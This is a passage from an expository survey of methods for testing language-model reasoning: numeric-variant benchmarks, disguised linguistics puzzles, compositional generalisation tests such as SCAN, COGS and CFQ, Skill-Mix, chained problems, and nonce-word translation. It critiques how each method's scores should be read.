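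They also counted the templates where a model solved the original but failed at least four of the five variants, which is the pattern that recall would produce. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each showed it for 7 of the 115 MATH templates, and none of the 33 models showed it for fewer than 5. It would be worth checking whether nearly every model fails the same few templates. If so, an error in the program that calculates the answers would be a simpler explanation than 33 separate cases of memorisation. Strict grading could have the same effect, because an answer had to match the key character for character.

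*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to produce variants without writing templates by hand. A language model reads a solved problem and turns it into a formula. In one GSM8K question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the formula is 48 + 48/2 = 72. The model then proposes new values, such as 30 and a fifth, and a program calculates the new answer, 30 + 30/5 = 36. Finally, the model lists the words that need changing and a program replaces them. "Half as many" has to become "a fifth as many", because just inserting a 5 would produce a different problem.

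This last step often goes wrong when a problem mentions the same quantity more than once, so Barker and colleagues discarded every variant that failed a series of automatic checks. They started with the questions that GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had answered correctly. Only 39% of those from GSM8K remained after the checks, compared with 94% from MAWPS and 96% from MultiArith, two benchmarks with shorter and more regular problems.

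On the surviving GSM8K variants, GPT-OSS scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6% and Gemma 4 31B 74.2%. Barker and colleagues report drops of 12, 19 and 26 points, measured from 100%. That baseline is correct only for GPT-OSS, because they had selected the questions it answered correctly. Gemma 4 had answered 1,627 of the 2,000 original questions correctly. Depending on how many of these were among the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved, Gemma 4 had solved between 80% and 86% of the questions behind the variants. Its real loss was therefore between 6 and 12 points, and the same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 a loss of between 1 and 7. Both estimates assume that the questions that survived the checks were about as hard as the others. If they were easier, the losses were larger.

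Even for GPT-OSS, 100% is a generous baseline, because some of its correct answers were probably lucky and it might not get them all right again. Barker and colleagues also warn that some replies were cut off or hard for their program to read, and that some faulty variants may have passed the checks.

On the other two benchmarks, all three models scored between 96.6% and 100% on the variants. Newer models can handle new numbers when a problem is short. Their scores are lower on GSM8K because its wording is longer and more varied, which either makes the problems harder for the models or makes errors in the variants more likely.

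### Disguised problems

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't remove everything a model already knows about it. An older approach is to change the rules. In base 9, for example, 27 + 62 is 100, and having seen many sums in base 10 helps a model little. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested models of that time, including GPT-4, on ordinary tasks and on versions with altered rules, and separately checked whether the models had understood the new rules. The models did much worse under the altered rules even where they had passed this check, but in most cases they still did better than guessing. They had some of the ability being tested, though less than their ordinary scores suggested.

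*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguises problems while keeping their rules. It uses 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the grammar and translate new phrases. A model that already knows the language can skip the reasoning. GPT-4o, from 2024, still answered 8% of the questions correctly with most of the necessary information removed from the puzzles, partly by translating directly into languages such as Welsh.

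Khouja and colleagues therefore respelled the languages by replacing letters consistently throughout each puzzle, treating combinations such as "sh" as single letters. They also removed the name of the language and other clues about where it is spoken. These changes reduced GPT-4o's score to 2% when it was not given the information needed to solve the puzzles.

Letters can't be replaced at random, because the rule that the solver has to find often depends on spelling. For example, the vowel in the Turkish ending for "without" depends on the last vowel of the word. The ending is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u, so "ev" (house) becomes "evsiz" and "tuz" (salt) becomes "tuzsuz". If the disguise swaps e with o and i with u, these become "ovsuz" and "tizsiz". The words are no longer Turkish, but the vowels still form the same pairs, so a solver can discover the rule in the same way.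 Swapping only e with o would break the pairs and make the puzzle much harder. Experts wrote a separate set of permitted replacements for every puzzle, and two medallists from the international competition checked a sample.

The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles. On the disguised ones, GPT-5 scored highest, at 48%. It solved 81% of the puzzles at the easiest level but only 31% at the hardest. Replies had to match the answer exactly, so a translation with one wrong ending scored zero.

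The drop of about 11 points has two likely causes, the loss of useful knowledge and the unfamiliar spelling. To estimate the effect of the spelling, Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people, each of whom saw either an original or a disguised version. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions, and reasoning models scored 5.8 points lower on the same six puzzles. These results give no sign that the disguise lowered the models' scores more than people's, but six easy puzzles can't show whether that holds for the whole benchmark.

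Comparing languages provides evidence that knowledge matters. The average loss was 59 points for the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and 57 for the Italian one, all languages with plenty of text for a model to learn from. Among the harder puzzles, the loss tended to be larger for languages with more speakers.

Memorised answers don't seem to be the main cause. Khouja and colleagues tested some of the models on five puzzles from the 2025 competition before the puzzles appeared online, and the disguise lowered scores by a similar amount. The models' training data couldn't have included those answers, but it could still have included the languages. Similarly, a model may do better on an original arithmetic question because its training data included that exact question, which is contamination, or because the question uses numbers and phrases that are common in the data, which is not.

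### What a lower score can still show

By late 2026, AI systems had proved major open theorems in mathematics, so lower scores on altered school problems can't show that language models are unable to reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues studied models from 2024, and their conclusion went further than the evidence even then, since GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points on the variants and o1-mini gained 1.5. But the theorems don't show that every model reasons well, or that a model that can prove a theorem will never make a mistake like subtracting kiwis from a count because they are small.

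A drop can show that a benchmark score is too optimistic. The 20 models that Długosz and colleagues tested scored 5.3 points lower on average when the numbers changed. Someone who wants to use a model on new problems will care about the lower score, whether the higher one came from contamination or from convenient numbers. A three-point lead on the original questions would also be a poor reason to choose one model over another, because losses on the variants ranged from almost nothing to 20 points.

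An unusually large drop in accuracy is also a good reason to examine a model more closely. Phi-2's 20-point drop looked like memorisation until Długosz and colleagues had a computer do the model's arithmetic. In *MATH-Perturb*, by contrast, one small model lost accuracy mainly on variants of problems from the public training set, which is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

A tester who wants to measure contamination itself should use many templates with a few variants each, and the variants should have about the same number load as their originals. The tester could also write new problems of the same kind and difficulty, keep them unpublished, and test the models on both these problems and variants of them. Nobody can have trained a model on the new problems, so any drop in score from them to their variants must come from something other than contamination, such as awkward numbers or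 faulty templates. If the drop on the public problems is clearly larger, the difference between the two drops is a fair estimate of how much the model gained from having seen the public problems.

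## Familiar parts in new combinations

A tester can also combine familiar parts in new ways, rather than keep a problem's structure and change its numbers as a template variant does. Someone who learns that "to dax" means to hop on one leg can immediately understand "dax twice", because they already know what "twice" means. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. A language model needs it because its training text can cover most words and methods, but never all the ways of combining them.

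### Withholding "jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the ability with a small artificial language called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and each command translates into one sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained small neural networks from scratch on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The networks had never processed any other text, so the researchers knew exactly which combinations were new.

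| Commands withheld from training | Best accuracy on them (2017) |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the last two experiments, the training set included the bare commands "turn left" and "jump" many times. The results differ because the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only in the translation of the bare command "jump". When Lake and Baroni added 8 longer commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks evidently needed many examples to do what a person would do by applying a rule. One network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

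Lake and Baroni concluded that such networks can't extract systematic rules from their training data. They conceded that the "jump" test may be too opaque for a network, because nothing in the training set indicates that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. An English speaker already knows this. The test therefore measures what a network can learn from SCAN alone. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) found that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, still fail on longer commands and new sentence patterns when trained only on SCAN. Specialised systems do much better, but *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) points out that the near-perfect ones need extra training data or drastic redesigns that nobody has shown to work beyond such tests.

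*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) used sentences closer to ordinary English. Networks had to translate each sentence into a formula that states who did what to whom. In training, the word "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test included sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". There were 21 such gaps between training and test, with 1,000 test sentences each. Some gaps withheld a whole structure. For example, the networks trained on clauses nested up to two deep ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") and were tested on three to twelve levels. They scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the familiar types and 16% to 35% on the gaps. New structures were harder than familiar words in new positions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes handling familiar words in new positions as merely filling fixed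 templates.

A model can also score low on COGS because of the benchmark's notation. For instance, a COGS formula labels each participant with the position of its word in the sentence, which adds nothing to the meaning. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three such details strongly affected scores, and questioned whether COGS measures understanding of meaning at all.

### How new is a combination?

Withholding one word or one length is a choice made by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted a number for how far a test departs from its training set. They call the basic parts atoms and the combinations compounds. A good test, in their view, has the same atoms in the same proportions as the training set, but very different compounds. They measure both differences with one formula:

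D = 1 − Σ p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

Here p_k is the share of item k in the training set and q_k is its share in the test set. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no items in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which weights the two sets equally. For compounds, α is 0.1, so D depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often.

Suppose a set of questions about films has only four atoms, "who", "did", "direct" and "produce".

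| Compound | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed …? | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Did … produce …? | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| Who produced …? | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| Did … direct …? | 0% | 5% | 50% |

Each atom makes up a quarter of the atoms in each of the three sets, so the atom divergence is 1 − 4 × (0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5) = 0. Set A shares no compounds with the test set, so its compound divergence is 1. For set B, the compound divergence is 1 − 2 × (0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9), or 0.21. A few examples of the tested compounds are enough to lower it this far because α is 0.1. With α at 0.5, it would be 0.68.

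Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that a network has to translate into database queries. A program searched for ways to divide the questions into training and test sets that kept the atom divergence at or below 0.02 and made the compound divergence as large as possible, about 0.7. Three network designs of the time scored at least 97% when the questions were divided at random, and between 15% and 19% on these harder divisions. Accuracy fell steadily as the compound divergence grew, and Keysers and colleagues concluded that the measure seems to capture the core difficulty.

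*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) disputes this. In its experiments, accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations of about 0.9. The formula allows for this. Suppose a test uses a single compound, and the training set is split equally among n compounds including that one. The divergence is then 1 − n^(−0.1), which is 0.21 for 10 compounds and 0.37 for 100. The more varied training set probably teaches a network more about combining parts, even though this measure puts it further from the test.

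### When the training text is most of the web

SCAN, COGS and CFQ all depend on control over the training set, which only the developer has for a modern chatbot. Developers train these models on much of the public web and rarely publish the text, so an outside tester can't be sure that a combination is new. The three tests are also online, so a model may have trained on them. Researchers still use them by training an existing model further on only the permitted combinations, as *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) does. But a model already trained on English has learned that "jump" behaves like "walk", so the withheld commands are not new to it in the way they were to the models tested in 2017.

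A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "United States" simply because many texts mention the actress and the country together. One way to avoid this is to exclude questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training, as Yang, Kassner and colleagues do in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*

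A stricter remedy is to invent the facts, which ensures that their combination is new. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers gave models of that year, including GPT-4o, further training on invented facts. Without writing out steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. However, a fact learned in brief extra training may be harder to use than one that appeared in thousands of documents, so the failure may not extend to ordinary knowledge.

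### Skill-Mix and its counting argument

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) relies instead on the number of possible combinations. It lists 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. A program draws k skills and one topic at random, and the model has to show all k skills in a text of at most k − 1 sentences on that topic. One draw combined the topic of duelling with four skills: self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and everyday physics. In GPT-4's text, a duellist called his victory as certain as an object's fall to the ground and said that only an uneven battlefield could defeat him. Yu and colleagues tried some four-skill questions themselves and took more than seven minutes on each.

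In 2023, GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of draws of two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six, counting the best of three attempts. No other model tested scored above 9% with four skills.

Yu and colleagues estimated how often a given combination would occur in GPT-4's training text, to argue that the model was not just repeating that text. Let p_s be the average share of texts that show a given skill, p_t the average share on a given topic, and L the number of texts. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of texts with k given skills on a given topic is p_s^k × p_t × L. After removing the 17 most common skills, Yu and colleagues estimated that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022, and L at most 50 billion, based on RedPajama, a public collection of web text. The last column of the table uses stricter grading, which gives no point for a skill that the model mentions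 by name.

| Skills | Expected texts per combination | Full marks for GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.068 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.00098 | 8% |

The argument fails with four skills because the training text could contain every combination several times. With five, the text can contain at most about 7% of the combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so even if it copied every combination it had seen, over 40% of its successes were new. With six skills, nearly all of its successes were new.

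The margin for five skills is small. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, and if it were twice the size of RedPajama, the expected 0.068 would become 0.136 and exceed the success rate. Skills may also cluster, because a writer who uses one rhetorical device tends to use others. Yu and colleagues confirmed independence only for pairs of skills. The result for six skills could hold despite both problems, because the success rate is about 80 times the expected figure. But it seems to be based on very few texts. If Yu and colleagues simply dropped every draw that contained a common skill, about 32 of the original 100 would remain, and 8% of 32 is two or three texts.

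A model can also produce a new combination of skills without combining them in a new way. To fit six skills into five sentences, it can put two in one sentence and one in each of the others, and any given pair of skills appears together in plenty of human writing. The text must still make sense as a whole, which makes the task harder, but how much harder depends on the grader.

Another language model graded the texts, and the scores depended heavily on which model it was. Llama 2 70B earned full marks on 28% of two-skill draws when GPT-4 graded its texts and on 90% when it graded its own. Model graders often favour models from their own family. Five researchers also graded a small sample by hand, and their marks differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a grader as a typical researcher, but there was no firm standard for what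 counts as showing a skill.

Practice also improves scores. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports that further training on texts that combine up to three skills made models better at combining four or five skills that were absent from that training. This is good evidence that models can learn to combine skills in general, but a newer model's high score might also come from practice with the format.

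### Chaining two school problems

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) avoided the need for a grader by joining arithmetic problems from GSM8K into 1,200 pairs. The answer to the first problem in each pair, called X, is a number in the second. In one pair, X is the number of female unicorns in the Scottish Highlands. A third of the world's 27 unicorns live there, and two thirds of those are female, so X is 6. In the second problem, Peter's locker holds X cubic inches, which is a quarter of what Zack's holds, and Zack's holds half as much as Timothy's, so Timothy's holds 48 cubic inches.

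As with the joined apple problem, the baseline is the product of a model's separate scores, S₁ on the first problems and S₂ on the second. Hosseini and colleagues subtract it from S_comp, the share of pairs that the model solves, and call the result the reasoning gap:

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

If a model solves each half 95% of the time and its errors on the two halves are independent, it should solve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the pairs. If it solves only 80%, Δ is −10.25 points. The assumption of independence matters little here, because the model would solve 95% of the pairs if the errors always fell on the same pairs and 90% if they never did. A score clearly below 90% therefore means that joining the problems lowered accuracy.

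Most models of 2024 fell short, and the small and cheap ones did so by the most. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but under 60% of these pairs of school problems. Contamination was not the main cause, because most models did about as well on second problems with a new number as on the originals. Some models made mistakes in the first problem because a second one followed it, while others solved the first correctly and then overlooked details in the second. Having both problems in the prompt lowered accuracy on the second only a little when it did not depend on the first, so models mostly had trouble using the earlier result.

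The letter X could be part of that difficulty. When Hosseini and colleagues tested the second problems alone, they replaced X with its value, but in the pairs the model has to read a problem containing a letter. Testing the second problem alone with the X left in and the statement "X is 6" added would separate the effect of the letter from the effect of pairing the problems.

### Longer chains and newer models

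*R-Horizon* (2025) extended the method to 25 reasoning models and chains of up to 16 problems. It links problems without changing their answers. For example, if one answer is 48 and the next problem contains 12, the 12 is replaced with "the previous answer minus 36". A model passes only if every answer in the chain is right. The table covers chains of five competition problems, and the expected score is the single-problem score raised to the fifth power.

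| Model and problems | One problem | Five, expected | Five, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |

On the 2024 problems, Qwen3 did almost as well as expected if its errors on each problem were independent. On the 2025 problems, both models fell far short of that level. Recall could explain part of the difference, because the 2024 problems had been online for longer and a model that remembers an answer doesn't need the link. The models had more trouble sustaining long work than passing on a result. Most errors were ordinary mistakes within a problem, relatively few concerned the links, and models often stopped before they had answered every problem.

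Models can get better at combined problems by training on them. Further training on single problems raised a small model's score on AIME 2024 from 48.3% to 57.9%, but its score on pairs of problems only rose from 16.4% to 16.7%. Training on pairs raised the single-problem score to 65.4% and the pair score to 34.1%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same pattern in operations on data structures, where practice on single operations barely helped with sequences of them.

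The strongest models can now handle long tasks if the steps are simple. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), GPT-5 carried out 2,176 steps of an easy task in a single reply, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) even found models doing better than the product rule predicts. The researchers, from Postman, a company that makes programming tools for connecting software systems, tested 19 models on jobs such as renewing an expired password token and then fetching a reading. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed 35% of chains of 20 tasks (0.949²⁰), but it completed 72.7%.

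This doesn't mean that chaining helped. The grader checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, and successful runs typically used about 14 calls for a chain of 20 tasks. Success was also correlated across steps, since a model that could handle the start of a job could usually handle the rest. This correlation matters far more over 20 steps than over two. With 95% accuracy at each of the 20 steps, the chain score could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, so the product is a weak baseline for long chains.

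Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, looked for failures to combine steps without using the product rule. GPT-5.4 divided 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps. Six open-weight models, one of them from 2024, attempted each step alone, and then the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the steps and their answers. Each model solved every tested step at least once in eight attempts but never the whole problem, even with the answers supplied, in 33% to 48% of the problems. Removing likely grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

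Those shares come from a deliberately difficult set of problems, because Wang and colleagues kept only those that an early Qwen model failed as a whole but could solve in steps. They also did not test the last step separately, since its answer is the answer to the whole problem. A model that fails even when given every intermediate result may just find the last step too hard, so the evidence does not fully support the paper's title.

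### Combining facts without writing anything down

Reasoning models have much less trouble with short chains of steps than older models did, apparently because they can write down the intermediate result. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on two-step questions, such as finding the opposite of a word and translating that opposite into Spanish. On questions where the model could do each step separately, GPT-4o, from 2024, failed to combine them 49% of the time, compared with 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini. The drop was smaller for DeepSeek's models, from 41% to 31%. Some of the remaining failures may be valid answers, because the answer key accepts only one opposite per word. For "bogus", it accepts "auténtico" (authentic), so a model that answers "genuino" (genuine) is marked wrong.

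Very small models still fail on simple cases. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three models with one to two billion parameters, including one from 2024, on 20 two-step chains of facts, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. Each model got at least 19 of the 20 facts right at each step but combined the two steps correctly in only 11 or 12 chains. A typical error was to stop after the first step and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

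Large models also have trouble combining facts when they must answer immediately. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results for questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts can have mentioned the two together, so a correct answer is unlikely to be a memorised association. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that combine two facts and 34% of those that combine three, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%.

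## Nonsense words and meaningless sentences

A tester can keep a sentence's grammar while removing its meaning. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, borrow an example from Andrew Ingraham, a schoolmaster who in 1903 asked readers to suppose that "the gostak distims the doshes". Nobody knows what a gostak is, but anyone who reads English can tell that there are several doshes and that a gostak can distim them. A tester can give such sentences to a language model to find out how much it gets from grammar alone.

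### Agreement in senseless sentences

In ordinary text, grammar and meaning usually lead to the same answer, so it is hard to tell which one a model used. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) gives the example "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", which has to continue with "bark" and not "barks". A model can get this right by finding the subject of the sentence, or just by associating barking with dogs rather than parks.

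In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues removed this shortcut by replacing every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They checked whether a network gave "finds" a higher probability than "find". Their networks were far smaller than today's models and had learned only to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles.

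Accuracy fell from 81.0% on the real sentences to 74.1% on the senseless ones in English, from 92.1% to 85.5% in Italian, from 94.7% to 80.8% in Hebrew and from 96.1% to 88.8% in Russian. A program that only counted short runs of words scored 43.4% on the senseless English sentences, which is worse than guessing. The networks had therefore learned some grammar that applies beyond neighbouring words, although the English figures come from only 41 original sentences.

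Some of the test sentences, however, were ungrammatical as well as meaningless. In the example above, "stay" doesn't normally take an object like "the shuttle". In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge small samples of sentences made by the same method. The raters accepted 35.9% of the English sentences as grammatical, 9.5% of the German ones and none of the 30 French ones. When Arps and colleagues used only replacements that occur elsewhere in the same grammatical role, the raters accepted between 72.5% and 86.7%. Broken grammar may therefore explain some of the accuracy that the networks lost in 2018. If so, the networks relied on meaning even less than their scores suggest.

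### Translating Jabberwocky text

Random real words still have meanings that could mislead a model, whereas nonce words have none. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, wrote a program that splits each content word into a stem and an ending, replaces the stem with a nonce word, and puts the ending back. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". Function words, numerals, punctuation and capital letters stay, and a word that occurs twice gets the same replacement both times. The program assigns the nonce words at random, so the letters of "scrill" contain no clue to "gum". (The respelled puzzles in LINGOLY-TOO did keep the patterns in the letters.)

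In Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's shortest example, a model translates "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". On its own, the sentence could just as well mean "He bought a small boat", so a model needs surrounding text to translate it reliably. A longer example comes from a sports article that they used on the day it appeared, before any model could have trained on it.

| Version | Text |
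|---|---|
| Original | in which he recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards with the Dolphins |
| With nonce words | in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs with the Phlal |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's translation | in which he had 88 receptions for 884 yards with the Eagles |

The numbers evidently helped, because they fit an American football season, and that context limits what the other words can mean. But the model named the wrong teams and got a fact about the player wrong. The article calls him underpaid, while the translation has him "put on waivers", meaning that his club was prepared to let him go.

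Restoring one word can make a translation much more accurate. When OpenAI's o3 translated a disguised post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw, it recovered the general situation but got many details wrong. After the researchers changed the nonce word "Splud" back to "Netherlands", o3's new translation was close to the original post, except that it was about beef instead of pork.

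Lupyan and Yang tested the ability on 150 passages of about 557 tokens each, with 50 from podcasts, 50 from screenplays and 50 from fiction. They used GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. In the prompt, they told the model that nonsense words had replaced the ordinary ones, and instructed it to translate as specifically as possible instead of using words like "something".

To score a translation, they used another model to turn it and the original into embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. If a and b are the two lists, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

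similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean similarity between a translation and its original was 0.59, with scores from 0.34 to 0.99. As a baseline, Lupyan and Yang compared each translation with a random other passage of the same genre. The mean for these pairs was 0.43, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

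They also removed other clues from the text. Similarity fell when they took out auxiliary verbs, prepositions or punctuation, or when they removed numerals and capital letters together. To their surprise, it didn't fall on average when they replaced every content word with "BLANK", although the scores varied more from passage to passage. A model can't tell which content words are repeated in such a text, so it apparently gets most of its information from the remaining function words. Passages with a larger share of function words were easier to translate.

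According to Lupyan and Yang, only reasoning models succeed at this task. Models that haven't been trained to follow instructions can't do it, and instruction-trained models that don't reason do it badly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1. These comparisons appear in a footnote without figures, so the size of the differences is unknown. The result is plausible because each guess about one word limits the possibilities for others, and a model that writes out its reasoning can revise earlier guesses.

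People have not taken the same test, but Lupyan and Yang describe an earlier experiment in which adults read a children's story of about 600 words in this style once. Of these adults, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which had replaced "cricket". Nobody in a group that had not seen the story chose that answer. So people can pick up some meaning from such text, but Lupyan and Yang consider the models' performance clearly superhuman.

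### What a similarity of 0.59 leaves out

The score of 0.99 was for a passage from *Great Expectations*, which GPT-5.1 restored almost word for word, including the narrator's surname, Pirrip. This is recall, although remarkably the passage's grammar was enough to trigger it.

To test whether recall also explains the other translations, Lupyan and Yang compared nine pairs of passages, each pair on the same topic. One passage in each pair came from a source in the model's training text, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The mean similarity was 0.69 for the published passages and 0.61 for the essays, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only nine pairs, the test could easily miss a real advantage for published text.

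An unpublished essay can still be about something the model already knows. In one essay, a film character moves "into an apartment downtown with his spouse". The disguised version reads "into an ghitch flount with his crurp", and the model translated it as "into an apartment building with his wife". It also correctly named the character Chow, although his made-up name, Wourge, gives no clue to this, so the model had probably recognised the film from its plot. The sports article is a better test because both its events and its wording were new, and the model got the names in it wrong.

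The similarity score does not measure this kind of partial success well. Lupyan and Yang found that it works well below 0.3 and above 0.7, but in between, a translation that gets the gist right and many details wrong can score the same as one that gets the gist wrong and some details right. The mean of 0.59 is in this middle range.

The baseline is also easy to beat. A translation that identified only the topic of a passage would be closer to its original than to a random passage of the same genre. In another example, the original explains that federal law overrides state law, and illustrates this with labels on hearing aids. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle but wrote about cigarettes. A fairer baseline would be a different passage on the same topic. Another useful test would be to count how many factual questions about each original a reader could answer from the translation.

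Results on Jabberwocky text may carry over between models less well than results on ordinary text. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, measured how far apart pairs of sentences lie in each model's internal activity and correlated these distances between models. The correlation was 0.34 for Jabberwocky sentences, about 0.48 for sentences with a single nonce word, and highest for natural sentences. However, Lupyan and Yang found that the reasoning models they tried agreed fairly well on which passages were hard, with correlations of about 0.7.

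### When a sentence pattern stands in for the question

It is impressive when a model uses grammar to recover a lost meaning, but it should not rely on grammar instead of meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that models learn to associate certain sentence patterns (sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, participle) with certain subject areas, and that this can override a prompt's meaning. They test for this association with five types of prompt.

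| Type | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | France |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | France |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | None |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | None |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | France |

The disfluent prompts use random words but keep the sequence of parts of speech. Shaib and colleagues report that a model still answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

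For a controlled test, they further trained three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples of simple facts, such as a place's country or a person's occupation. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on facts in their usual pattern (in-domain) and in a pattern from another subject area (cross-domain). The table shows the share of correct completions. For antonym and disfluent prompts, a "correct" completion is the stored fact, so a low score is better.

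| Model and pattern | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, in-domain | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B, cross-domain | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B, in-domain | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B, cross-domain | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B, in-domain | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B, cross-domain | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

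Reversing the meaning of an in-domain prompt made almost no difference. The models still gave the stored fact at least 90% of the time, so they were evidently ignoring the changed words. With random words, they gave it only 13% to 24% of the time. The random words followed the same pattern, so the pattern alone can't have triggered the answers. The models also needed some of the usual words, or at least a coherent sentence.

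The study's most memorable example therefore belongs to a type of prompt that these models mostly handled well. When a model answers "France" to it, the word "Paris" may be enough to produce that answer, since nothing else in the sentence suggests one. Shaib and colleagues allow for this, as they expect a model that has simply memorised the Paris–France pair to do well in every pattern, including those from other subject areas.

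The large cross-domain drops are harder to interpret because they probably come in part from ambiguous questions. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague wording, so that the sentence for a country states only that a place has "a fundamental association with" it. The sentence pattern was therefore the main clue in training to which kind of fact was wanted, and the models learned to use it. A writer has a birthplace, an occupation and a native language, and a vague sentence in the wrong pattern doesn't make clear which one to give.

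Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. When classifying text as positive or negative, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.69 on in-domain synonym prompts and 0.36 on cross-domain ones. But the researchers could not see which patterns were in GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as in-domain if the model answered the exact prompt correctly and as cross-domain if it didn't. A model that fails a question will tend to fail it again when words are replaced with synonyms, so this method would produce a drop even if sentence patterns had no effect.

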